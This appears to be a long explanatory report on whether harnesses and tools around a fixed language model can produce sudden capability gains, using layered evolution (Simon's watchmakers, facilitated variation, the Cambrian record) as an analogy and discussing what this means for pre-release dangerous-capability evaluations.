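# Layered progress in AI: sudden gains from tools and scaffolding, and the limits set by the base model

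## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system built on a language model combines a trained model, which takes in text and produces more text, with ordinary program code, which supplies the model with information and carries out the actions its output calls for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, when it ran inside the test's standard software. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% inside software that kept its earlier reasoning available from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

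A new model takes months to train, but a programmer can rewrite the code around an existing one in days. If the code alone can produce large gains, a system's abilities can jump without any change to the model, much as evolution sometimes sped up by rearranging existing parts. Whether such jumps happen is a separate question from whether the model's own competence limits how far they can go. Both questions require a few definitions.

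### Models, weights and budgets

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output on examples. A model's weights are the very long list of numbers that training produces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Both stages change the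 model's weights, while code added around the model later leaves them unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues use "base model" for the network that pretraining produces. In this report, that network is the "pretrained model", and "base model" means the network after all training, including post-training, whose weights stay fixed while something else varies. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, the base model is the fully trained GPT-6 Astra.

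Running a trained model is called inference. Software first converts the input text into a sequence of tokens, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token typically stands for a word or part of a word. The model produces new tokens bit by bit, and software converts them back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one inference call, including both input and output.

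Inference does not change a model's weights, so the model can use only what is already in its weights or currently in its context window. It has access to yesterday's work, the contents of a file or the outcome of its last move only if software puts that information in the window. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that a frozen model behaves differently depending on the instructions, examples and retrieved documents it receives, so the selection, order and compression of this material are a main determinant of its behavior.

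An inference budget is the computing, tokens or money spent on running a model on a task. A larger budget allows longer chains of reasoning or more attempts. Elaborate software often uses more tokens, so it is easy to confuse a gain from better software with a gain from more spending. In the opening case, the higher-scoring run cost about $17,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000, so the gain did not come from more spending.

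### One task, three steps

The harness is the code around the model. Older texts and many current ones call it a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". An agent is a model together with a harness that lets it act over many steps. One example is Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Bolin, an engineer at the company, follows it through a small job in which a user wants an architecture diagram added to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

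The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must get permission, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model has no access to the README, so it responds to this prompt with a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the file.

The harness then runs that command on the user's computer, appends the tool call and the text of the file to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. With the README in its context window, the model can output a second tool call that writes a diagram into the file, and the harness runs that too.

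The harness then adds the result of the edit to the prompt and runs the model a third time. The model now outputs only a message that the diagram is in place, with no tool call. The harness treats a message without a tool call as the end of the turn and hands control back to the user.

The model ran three times in this job, with the same weights each time. The control loop connected the runs. It is the part of the harness that calls the model, acts on its output and calls it again until a stopping condition holds. The tools let the model's output affect the world. A longer job would also need context management. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and the growing prompt would eventually overflow the context window, so past a certain length Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Many harnesses also have a memory, made up of notes, plans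 and files kept outside the window that the harness can load again later.

A harness can call other models too. It might have a cheaper model search for relevant files, or a different one check the finished diagram. Guo and colleagues allow for this by letting the model part of an agent be a set of models, with the harness selecting which one runs at each step. The base model is fixed only if every model in the set is fixed. An agent that improves because someone added a stronger helper model has gained new weights.

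Context management accounts for the difference in the opening case. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already examined the official harness with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI concluded that "evals rarely measure models in isolation." The company has an interest in settings that raise its own scores, and its post recommends its own programming interface, but ARC Prize, which runs the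 test, later measured a large effect itself.

### Attempts at a definition

The usual shorthand is "agent = model + harness". Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credit its spread to a series of articles that an engineer named Trivedy wrote in early 2026 for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the same rule in its bluntest form: whatever is not the model is the harness. Guo and colleagues write the agent as a pair,

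A = ⟨M, H⟩,

where M is the model or set of models and H the harness. They then split H into six parts: an interface that turns raw signals from the environment into something the model can use, a context manager, a control loop, an interface that turns the model's output into actions, a store for the state of the work and its products, and a layer that verifies results and enforces limits.

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, wants a stricter concept, one that can exclude cases. On this account a system is an agent harness if and only if it has four things while the task is running:

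- a loop in which each step depends on what the previous step turned up;
- tools through which the model can alter an external environment as well as read it;
- context management that selects material by its content (cutting off old text when the window is full does not qualify);
- at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on tool calls or an automatic rerun of a program's tests.

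The strict and loose definitions classify some real systems differently. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines of code, keeps its entire history in the prompt without selecting from it. Barbaste and colleagues count it among their eleven harnesses, but Macedo's condition on context would exclude it. The loose definition works better for comparing systems with the same weights. Such comparisons are meant to measure the effect of changes like moving from keeping everything to selecting what matters, and under the strict definition only the system after that change would have a harness.

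The word "harness" has two meanings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the agent harness, which enables a model to act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The two overlap in ARC-AGI-3 because the software that runs the games also determines what the model can retain from one move to the next. Here, "harness" means the agent harness unless otherwise specified.

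The model and the harness affect each other's contributions, so the plus sign in the formula does not mean simple addition. Products such as Codex and Claude Code pair a particular model with a particular harness, and Hugging Face notes that their makers design and optimize the two together. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so a harness that deletes this reasoning runs them in conditions they were not trained for. The same deletion might harm another model's performance less. The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, whereas earlier systems left these to the harness. The two contributions can be cleanly separated only in a comparison that holds the weights constant.

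An upper layer is anything that reorganizes a model's existing competence without changing it. Examples include harnesses, tools, and teams of agents that divide a job among themselves.

### Two claims

The burst claim is that upper layers can suddenly and greatly increase what a system can do while the base model stays fixed. The limit claim is that base-level competence limits the size of those gains. Base-level competence is how reliably the model does the single steps that make up longer work, such as reading an error message correctly or noticing that a plan has failed.

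The version of the limit claim worth testing is that, on tasks where the model contributes the steps, a given model's ceiling is low enough to matter in practice and rises and falls with the reliability of those steps. The claim is restricted to such tasks because a harness that contains a chess program can play chess at that program's level whatever model it wraps. A weaker version of the claim is trivially true, since no harness will get useful work out of a network that emits random text.

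Either of the two claims could be true without the other. Suppose that only the burst claim holds. Models would then resemble computer processors, in that a slow processor with enough memory and time can compute whatever a fast one can, given the right program. A model might get a certain step right only one time in five, but if the harness can check answers reliably, twenty independent attempts will include a right one about 99 times in 100. If every step had such a check and the harness split hard steps into easier ones, a weak model could match a strong one by using more computation. Old models would improve suddenly whenever somebody wrote a better harness, and nobody would find a level at which these gains stopped.

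Now suppose that only the limit claim holds. Every large jump in ability would then come with new weights, and almost any sensible harness would get most of the performance a model is capable of. Further engineering would add a few points, then stop helping at a level that differed from model to model. Extra attempts would help little, since a model that cannot tell a good plan from a bad one would keep picking bad ones, and a team of its copies would have the same weakness.

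Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison supports the claim about bursts, at least on one test. It is weak evidence about the limit, because a score of 98.6% leaves almost no room to see where the gain would otherwise have stopped. A better test of the limit would apply the same harness change to weaker models, or to tasks that remain hard with the new harness.

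### A test in January, a different agent in December

The answer matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator might check, before release, whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network. A failed attempt is a fact about one agent, made up of the model's weights and the harness and budget the evaluator had, but the evaluator will probably report that the model itself cannot do it.

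The agent will almost certainly change over the next year, even if the weights do not. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers keep updating a system after release by changing what it connects to. Customers also build their own harnesses. If the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can use it in a harness built later.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict real-world usefulness or risk. They stress cases where a system does better on the test than in practice. If the burst claim is true, there is also the opposite danger, that a system looks harmless in testing and becomes capable later without new training. Neither of ARC Prize's two harnesses is meant to catch this. The standard one compares models under equal, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how a model performs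 with the features its maker designed for it. A safety evaluator needs to know the most capability anyone could get from the weights for as long as they are in use.

How hard that is depends on which claims hold. Without bursts, one careful test with a competent harness and a modest allowance for later improvement would be enough for the year. If bursts happen and the limit claim also holds, the score on the whole task is a poor guide, but the evaluator can measure how reliably the model performs the separate steps a break-in requires, and use this to try to derive a ceiling that will still hold when the harness changes. If bursts happen and there is no such limit, a result from January may no longer hold by June. The evaluator would then have to test again each time the tools improve, and the developer would have to rely on controlling who can run the model and what they can connect it to.

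## How layers speed up evolution

By about 516 million years ago, the seas held a rich community of animals, including predators, as Budd describes in *At the Origin of Animals* (2013). Rocks from the start of the Cambrian period, some 25 million years older, hold mostly burrows, tubes and small shells. Palaeontologists call this change the Cambrian explosion, and it followed some three billion years in which most life was single-celled.

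One explanation is that cells took a very long time to acquire their basic machinery, and evolution could then produce legs, jaws and eyes quickly by putting that machinery to new uses. Supporting this explanation requires a reason why reusing existing parts would save so much time, and evidence that the slow stage came first in the history of animals.

### The two watchmakers

The best-known explanation of why layers speed up evolution is a parable in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora's watches are just as complex, but he builds them from stable units. Ten parts make a small subassembly, ten of those make a larger one, and ten of the larger ones make a watch.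 When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

Simon estimated that if the telephone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part, Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. This estimate is twice the correct figure, which Saltzer (1996) derives in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, teaching notes for an MIT engineering course.

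Call the chance of an interruption p. Adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before every try the watchmaker must have all the earlier parts in place. If Sₖ is the expected number of steps needed to get k parts together, then

Sₖ = T + T × Sₖ₋₁, with S₀ = 0,

which works out at

Sₖ = (Tᵏ − 1)/p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each unit of ten, and a watch takes 111 units (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps. Tempus therefore takes 1,973 times as many steps as Hora. Simon mistakenly counted only about five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is the number of parts he loses when interrupted, but most of his attempts run to the end and use all ten steps.

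The saving comes from the exponent k, which is 1,000 for Tempus and at most 10 for Hora. It also depends heavily on how often work is interrupted, so layers help where long constructions usually fail. If the telephone rang only once in a thousand steps, Tempus would need 1,720 steps by the same formula and Hora 1,116, a ratio of about 1.5. If it never rang, Hora would be slower, taking 1,110 steps to Tempus's 1,000.

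Simon applied the parable to evolution by replacing the watchmaker with parts that drift into a small space and may drift apart again before they form anything stable. Nobody directs the process, but stable combinations persist and become the parts of larger ones. Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously because the assumptions are unrealistic, though he thought those assumptions understated the advantage of layers.

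If every level joins about the same number of units, the model predicts that each level takes about as long to evolve as the one below it. The total time then grows with the number of levels, and evolution does not accelerate. Simon suggested, "with more illustrative than literal intent", that many-celled organisms may have taken roughly as long to evolve from single cells as single cells took to evolve from large molecules. Progress looks sudden only when the count starts after the earlier levels are built. Hora finishes a watch in about 11 steps once he has ten large units, but those units took more than 1,100 steps to build.

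Simon applied the argument to everything from atoms to empires, but he took for granted that stable units exist and fit together. One drawback of hierarchies, according to Saltzer, is that the right one can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. For the argument to hold for animals, someone has to show what the stable units are and why new combinations of them work so often.

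### Old parts under new control

*The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) argues that most of the bodily traits that evolved since the Cambrian arose from changes in gene regulation. Most genes are stretches of DNA that encode proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. Other stretches of DNA are regulatory and affect when, where and in what amount a cell makes each protein. Changes in regulation bring existing proteins together in new combinations, at new times and in new places. Gerhart and Kirschner call this older machinery "conserved core processes" because it is nearly the same across very different animals, and they trace it to four episodes of innovation before the Cambrian.

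Genome comparisons show that 79% of the mouse's genes have pre-Cambrian sequences. Of all its genes, 23% have recognizable relatives in bacteria and similar simple cells, a further 29% in fungi, plants and other complex organisms that are not animals, and a further 27% in animals without a backbone or its forerunner. Actin, a protein of the cell's skeleton, is 91% identical in yeast and humans. Animals also have surprisingly few genes. Most, from sea anemones to people, have 20,000 to 25,000, while yeast has 6,400 and the gut bacterium *E. coli* 4,600. Gerhart and Kirschner take this as a sign that complexity comes from combining a modest number of parts in many ways.

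These figures are stronger evidence for the age of the parts than for the role of regulation. A fifth of the mouse's genes are newer, and Gerhart and Kirschner list several important additions after the Cambrian, including proteins of bone, hair and skin, and the adaptive immune system.

They argue that new combinations work because of what they call weak regulatory linkage, in which a simple signal sets off a complex response without containing any instructions for it. The responding process can already produce the whole response by itself but normally inhibits itself, and the signal only removes the inhibition. The signal and the response need not fit each other chemically, so a mutation can attach an old response to a new signal without redesigning either.

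The growth of the nervous system in a vertebrate embryo is an example. In 1924 Spemann and Mangold described a small group of cells, the "organizer", that causes its neighbours to develop into the central nervous system. The neighbours would form nervous tissue unprompted, but they exchange a signal that inhibits it. The organizer secretes a few substances that block this signal without attaching to the neighbours themselves, so it does not supply the detailed instructions that biologists long thought it must. A change in where or when an embryo releases these substances can therefore move or resize a complicated structure.

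Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, applies the same reasoning to the finches of the Galápagos, whose beaks range from ones shaped like forceps to ones shaped like nutcrackers. Darwin thought such differences must have built up in very small steps. If only the upper beak grew, it would no longer meet the lower one, and a beak that outgrew the skull and its muscles would be useless. But a developing bird already has mechanisms that adjust these parts to one another as they grow. In Cliff Tabin's experiments, adding BMP4, a protein that promotes bone growth, produced bigger beaks that still worked, and the head changed shape with them. Many mutations can alter the strength of the BMP4 signal, so evolution could reach the same well-fitted result in many ways. The experiments show that one simple change can produce a large and coherent difference, but not that the wild finches evolved this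 way.

This supplies what was missing from Simon's parable, because the units adjust to whatever they join as well as holding together. How they came to be that way is a puzzle, since natural selection favours what is useful now, not what might be useful later. Kirschner suggests that the capacity to evolve may be a by-product of mechanisms that help an animal cope with injury, diet and growth during its own life. He also suggests that repeated extinctions may have left behind the lineages best at varying, an idea he says makes traditional evolutionary biologists uneasy. Biologists also disagree about what "evolvability" means. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* contrasts the developmental sense, which concerns the variation that growing bodies can produce, with the sense common in population genetics, which concerns how well a population responds to selection.

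### Simulated evolution under changing goals

*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) used computer simulations to look for conditions in which selection, without foresight, produces organisms that are good at changing. The simplest "organisms" were small logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, w and z, and one output. A string of bits, the genome, encoded each circuit's wiring. The program scored each circuit by how often it gave the right output across all combinations of inputs, then copied the better circuits with random mutations. It repeated this for 100,000 generations.

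Some populations had the same goal throughout:

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. For other populations the goal changed every 20 generations. In each change one XOR became EQ, which is true when the inputs are the same, or an EQ changed back to XOR. All the goals therefore consisted of the same kinds of subgoal in different combinations. In a parallel set of simulations the organisms were RNA molecules, the goal was a folded shape like a cloverleaf, and a change of goal opened or closed one of its loops.

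After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often satisfy a switched goal within a single generation. One or two mutations were usually enough, although the switch altered about half of the circuit's correct outputs. Populations that had evolved under the fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. The circuits that adapted quickly had evolved a separate module for each subgoal, and particular positions in the genome worked as triggers. A mutation at one of these positions switched one module from XOR to EQ and left the others almost unchanged. These triggers, which evolved without being designed, are a simple form of weak linkage.

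Populations might adapt to past goals only by relying on a stored memory of them, so Parter and colleagues also tested goals that neither kind of population had met. They mixed the two kinds in equal numbers and recorded whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar subgoals in an unfamiliar way, the descendants of the populations with changing goals took over in about 75% of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When one subgoal was new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs but had no significant advantage in the RNA model. When the new goal was a random function that did not break down into the familiar pattern of parts, the two kinds took over equally often.

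So the populations had become good at adapting only to changes of the same family as those in their history. The drawback was that their circuits usually contained more gates than the best solution to any single goal. When Parter and colleagues then held the goal constant and added even a slight pressure towards smaller circuits, the adaptability disappeared within a few tens of generations. One prediction of Gerhart and Kirschner's theory also failed in these models. Populations that adapt easily should carry more genetic variation, but these carried less.

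How far this applies to real organisms depends on whether natural environments change in a modular way. Parter and colleagues argue that they often do, since an animal in a new habitat must still find food, avoid predators and reproduce, but under a different combination of circumstances. However, they assumed this pattern when they wrote the goals, so the simulations cannot confirm that it occurs in nature.

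### How parts lock together

Mittenthal, Caetano-Anollés and Caetano-Anollés (2012), in *Biphasic patterns of diversification and the emergence of modules*, propose that a new layer forms out of the one below in two phases, a process that neither the parable nor the simulations describe. At the start of the first phase, the parts interact weakly and associate in many ways. They multiply, vary and compete. As selection favours the associations that perform best, the parts come to depend on one another more closely, many variants die out, and the survivors join into a module. In the second phase, the module begins to vary and combine with other modules, and it becomes a part for the next layer up. Diversity is lowest when the module forms and then rises again, so a graph of diversity over time would have the outline of an hourglass.

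The tight linkage in this account is between parts of the same module, so it is compatible with the weak linkage that Gerhart and Kirschner describe between modules. Weak linkage lets a finished module vary and find new uses without disturbing the rest of the system.

One of their examples is the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate DNA into protein, which is nearly the same in all living things. Mittenthal and colleagues draw on a model in which early cells swapped genes freely and different communities of cells used different codes. Cells that shared a code could use one another's new genes, so communities with good codes grew at the expense of others, and their growth made the code more standard. Eventually the parts of the translation machinery fitted together so tightly that foreign parts no longer worked in it. Inheritance from parent to offspring replaced free exchange,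 and the separate lineages that form the tree of life could begin to diverge.

Mittenthal and colleagues see the same hourglass pattern in protein domains, the compact folded units from which cells build larger proteins. They estimated each domain's age from how widely and abundantly it occurs in hundreds of genomes. New families of domains appeared quickly at first, then more slowly, and then quickly again as the main divisions of life separated. During the second fast period, the number of proteins that combined several domains also rose sharply. The dating assumes that domains spread at a roughly steady rate, which Mittenthal and colleagues concede may not hold for all of them, and they offer their account as a hypothesis. An hourglass can also have other causes. Embryos of related animals are most alike midway through development, and Kirschner and Gerhart, whom they cite, suggest that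 this middle stage may have evolved before the stages on either side of it.

If the two-phase account is right, the idea of a slow base needs revising. There would have been a lot of variation early on, and the slow stretch would have come in the middle, while the parts were becoming integrated.

### The Cambrian evidence

*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast early animals changed. The Ediacaran is the period before the Cambrian, from roughly 635 to 539 million years ago. Its fossils are too sparse to show the changes directly, so Guo and colleagues worked from a dated family tree of animals and their nearest relatives. They estimated the amount of change along each branch and divided it by the branch's duration. They used 203 protein-coding genes from 66 species or larger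 groups for molecular change, and 2,232 traits, most recorded as present or absent, for bodily change.

They then sorted traits by function, with some traits in more than one group. Development and reproduction accounted for 564 traits, feeding for 439, locomotion for 377 and the nervous system for 299. Another 942 were features that fossilize well.

Developmental traits changed fastest in the early or middle Ediacaran (the paper gives both), and their rate of change stayed high until late in the period. Feeding and locomotion changed fastest later, around the boundary with the Cambrian, as did the body overall. The nervous system's peak is harder to date because its fastest changes fall on a few short branches, where the estimates are least certain. This order fits the layered account, since changes in how animals build their bodies came before the greatest changes in how they ate and moved.

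The speeds fit the simple story of a slow base and a fast top much less well. The branch from the origin of the animal lineage to the last common ancestor of all living animals has one of the highest rates of bodily change in the study, and only developmental traits were comparably fast there. The developmental base of animal life therefore evolved quickly. The top was not explosive either, since peak rates were only about ten times the background level and elevated rates lasted for tens of millions of years. Guo and colleagues conclude that there was no Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. In their view, explosions of ecology and diversity around the start of the Cambrian built on an earlier explosion of new traits.

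Someone defending the simple story could reply that the true base is older: the cellular machinery that Gerhart and Kirschner place in their four earlier episodes. The study follows animals and their nearest relatives, so it cannot test that. But if we count whatever happened to evolve slowly as the base, the simple story no longer predicts anything.

Molecular and bodily rates were almost uncorrelated. How fast a branch's proteins changed accounts for about 7% of the variation in how fast bodies changed on it (R² = 0.07). Grouping the branches into ten-million-year intervals did not reveal a connection either. This fits facilitated variation, in which new bodies come from changes in regulation and not from new proteins. The support is weak, though, because the analysis used the protein sequences of the 203 genes and left out regulatory DNA, where the important changes would be under the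 theory. Errors in both sets of rates would also hide a correlation.

The dates are also disputed. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other timescales, one that places the origin of animals before the Ediacaran and one that places it about 565 million years ago. Overall bodily change peaked near the Cambrian boundary on every timescale, but on the youngest one the molecular peak moved into the early Cambrian. The order in which traits changed is probably more reliable than any date, because many of the fast developmental changes lie on the deepest branches of the tree, which come first on every timescale. Guo and colleagues say they have no confidence in the apparent slowdown after the peak. Most of the sampled lineages arose between 600 and 500 million years ago, so the later branches are long and bursts of change average out along them.

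Part of the apparent early speed may come from studying only the groups that survived. Budd and Jackson (2016), in *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian and the origins of the crown group*, simulated family trees in which lineages split and died out at random, and kept only the trees that lasted to the present. The faster a group had diversified, the closer the last common ancestor of its living members was to the group's origin. They argue that groups which diversify early and fast are the most likely to escape extinction, so anyone who studies living groups will find fast beginnings. They don't deny that the Cambrian radiation happened, but their argument means that a tree built from survivors can exaggerate its speed. If they are right, extinct groups should have diversified more slowly at first, which can be tested.

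The trigger may also have come from outside the animals. Budd describes a conventional view in which oxygen rose after a glaciation about 582 million years ago and made large bodies possible. Later, burrowing animals churned up the sea floor, which destroyed the habitat of older organisms and opened new ways of living. On this view, chemistry and ecology determined when the explosion happened, and a stock of reusable parts affected only how animals could respond. We can't use the trait data to tell whether this view is right. Guo and colleagues point out that a trait has to exist before it can have ecological effects, so we should expect a delay between the two whatever ended the delay.

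### What old parts prevent

The conservation that makes core processes dependable also limits how they can change. Most mutations that alter the working parts of a core protein are harmful, and Gerhart and Kirschner accept that selection has in effect ruled out large parts of the genome as sources of useful variation. But they argue that because the core stays the same and tolerates different circumstances, regulatory changes around it are less likely to kill the animal and more likely to be useful.

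Some biologists have used this to explain why the basic body plans of animals appeared early and then stayed stable. In their view, early development was flexible until later structures came to depend so heavily on certain genetic circuits, called kernels, that any change to them did too much damage. The biologist Rupert Riedl had earlier called such dependence "burden". A rival explanation is that new body plans could still arise, but existing animals already occupied every ecological niche. Budd and Jackson note that no test has decisively separated the two explanations, and that nobody has published a family tree that shows the genetic constraints building up over time.

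Conserved genes can still change, as an experiment with bacteria shows. In the long-term evolution experiment, twelve populations of *E. coli* evolve in simple, constant laboratory conditions. In *Core Genes Evolve Rapidly in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Maddamsetti, Hatcher and colleagues (2017) identified 1,968 core genes shared by 60 strains of the species, then examined the experimental populations after 50,000 generations. In the six populations that had kept a normal mutation rate, core genes made up about 48.5% of the protein-coding DNA but had 123 of the 174 mutations that alter a protein (71%). Mutations that leave the protein unchanged were split evenly, with ten in core genes and ten in other genes, so the excess reflects selection rather than a higher mutation rate in core genes.

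The mutations changed positions that hardly vary in nature. Of 96 core proteins with such mutations, only seven showed any variation at the same positions across the 60 wild and laboratory strains. Some of the changes appear to have fine-tuned a protein rather than disabled it. Maddamsetti and colleagues suggest that these genes have to balance many competing demands in the wild, and that a simple, constant environment removes most of those demands. If so, the genes hardly varied in the wild because of those demands, and could change once most of them were gone.

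The result does not transfer directly to animals. The core genes here are those shared by all strains of one bacterial species, which is a much weaker standard than being shared by yeast and humans. Only 163 of the 1,968 core genes had any protein-altering mutations in lineages with a normal mutation rate. An animal's core processes also serve many tissues at every stage of life, and most of those functions remain necessary when its habitat changes.

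## The argument from evolution to AI

Neither Simon's parable nor the history of animals is about software, so applying them to AI takes an argument. It has four premises:

1. In the history of life, upper layers arose quickly once the lower ones existed.
2. They arose quickly because the lower layers made them cheap.
3. AI systems have matching layers, with the trained model below and harnesses, tools and teams of agents above.
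4. The cause that made upper layers cheap in biology also works in AI.

If all four premises are true, we should expect capability bursts, meaning large, quick gains from an upper layer while the base model stays fixed. We should also expect the base model to limit those gains. Researchers have argued over versions of these premises since the late 1980s, first in debates about how to build robots and later in debates about how suddenly AI might advance.

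### Brooks's timeline

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave a well-known version of the first two premises in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, photosynthetic plants a billion years after that, and fish about 550 million years ago. Later arrivals were closer together: insects 450 million years ago, reptiles 370 million, mammals 250 million, primates 120 million, the forerunners of the great apes 18 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge goes back a few hundred years. Some copies of the paper date agriculture to 19,000 years ago and others to 10,000. The smaller figure fits the archaeology better, but the argument works with either.

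Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are all "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. This ability took most of evolution's time to develop, so he thought it was the hard part and that AI researchers should start there too. He built robots from simple behaviors, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, and added more complex ones on top once those worked reliably.

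The list exaggerates the acceleration because it begins with all of life and ends with the inventions of one species. Any list that narrows to its author's own species will have entries closer together in time near the end. Brooks was more cautious in a companion paper, *Intelligence without reason*, where he wrote that human-level intelligence "did not suddenly leap onto the scene" and warned against copying biology too closely.

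Reason may have taken a great deal of work to develop, even if it arrived quickly. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply in the same journal volume, Kirsh (1991) writes that once people had language, they could store precise knowledge and pass it to their children. This transmission is much faster than genetic change, and Kirsh suggests that it might account for the "shockingly brief" time in which humans developed their higher mental skills.

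Kirsh also doubts that reason is only a small addition to sensing and acting. He summarizes Brooks's position as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Having a concept here means being able to pick out a property that several things share and consider whether other things share it. Kirsh agrees that a creature can do a lot without concepts, as long as what it can perceive at each moment is enough to determine a safe next move. A jigsaw puzzle meets this condition because a piece that fits never spoils a later move. But many human activities require a person to predict what others will do, prepare for something out of sight, or take advice. Even making tea requires some thought. A person may pour and stir without thinking, but has to think to match the cups to the number of guests and load the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlor.

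*Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) disputes the advice to start with bodies, arguing that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. It proposes building "softbots", software robots that work in real operating systems and databases. A softbot senses its environment by running commands, such as one that lists the files in a folder, and acts on it by running others. Researchers could build and test softbots cheaply, without first solving problems of vision and balance that had little to do with planning. The design is still in use, and Codex, which reads and edits files by running commands, is a softbot in this sense.

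### Does time taken measure difficulty?

Brooks's inference treats the time evolution spent on an ability as a measure of how hard the ability is. That works only if evolution was selecting for it at a steady rate. Let D be the total amount of selection an ability requires and s the amount it receives per year. The time taken is then

T = D/s.

A long time can mean that the problem was hard (large D) or that selection was weak (small s), and a short time can mean that the problem was easy or that selection was intense.

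In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had drawn much the same inference as Brooks. He observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that human senses and movement rest on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

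Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that this leaves out s. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil attributes this to weak selection for communication over most of its history, since being good at it gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species is bad at it. For evolution to have made humans very good at something, the ability must be both old and important for survival or reproduction. Vision and muscle control meet both conditions, while the reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent.

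If Erdil is right, the evolutionary timeline is much stronger evidence of how good humans are at reasoning than of how hard reasoning is. Evolution has had little time to improve human reasoning, so a machine may not need to be very good at it to match us. Erdil suggests that a wide gap between typical and outstanding people with equal training is a sign that evolution has had little time to improve an ability. Nearly everyone walks well, but mathematicians differ enormously in what they produce.

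*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a more basic objection, that nobody has tested whether the paradox is true. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, because those are the interesting ones. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and many that seem hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Anyone who leaves out those two groups will find that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, so the long delay had more to do with when researchers had suitable chips than with how hard vision is.

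### Mathematics before stairs

Events have since tested both the order in which Brooks expected AI to develop and the claim that reason is easy. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein (2026), an outside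 mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

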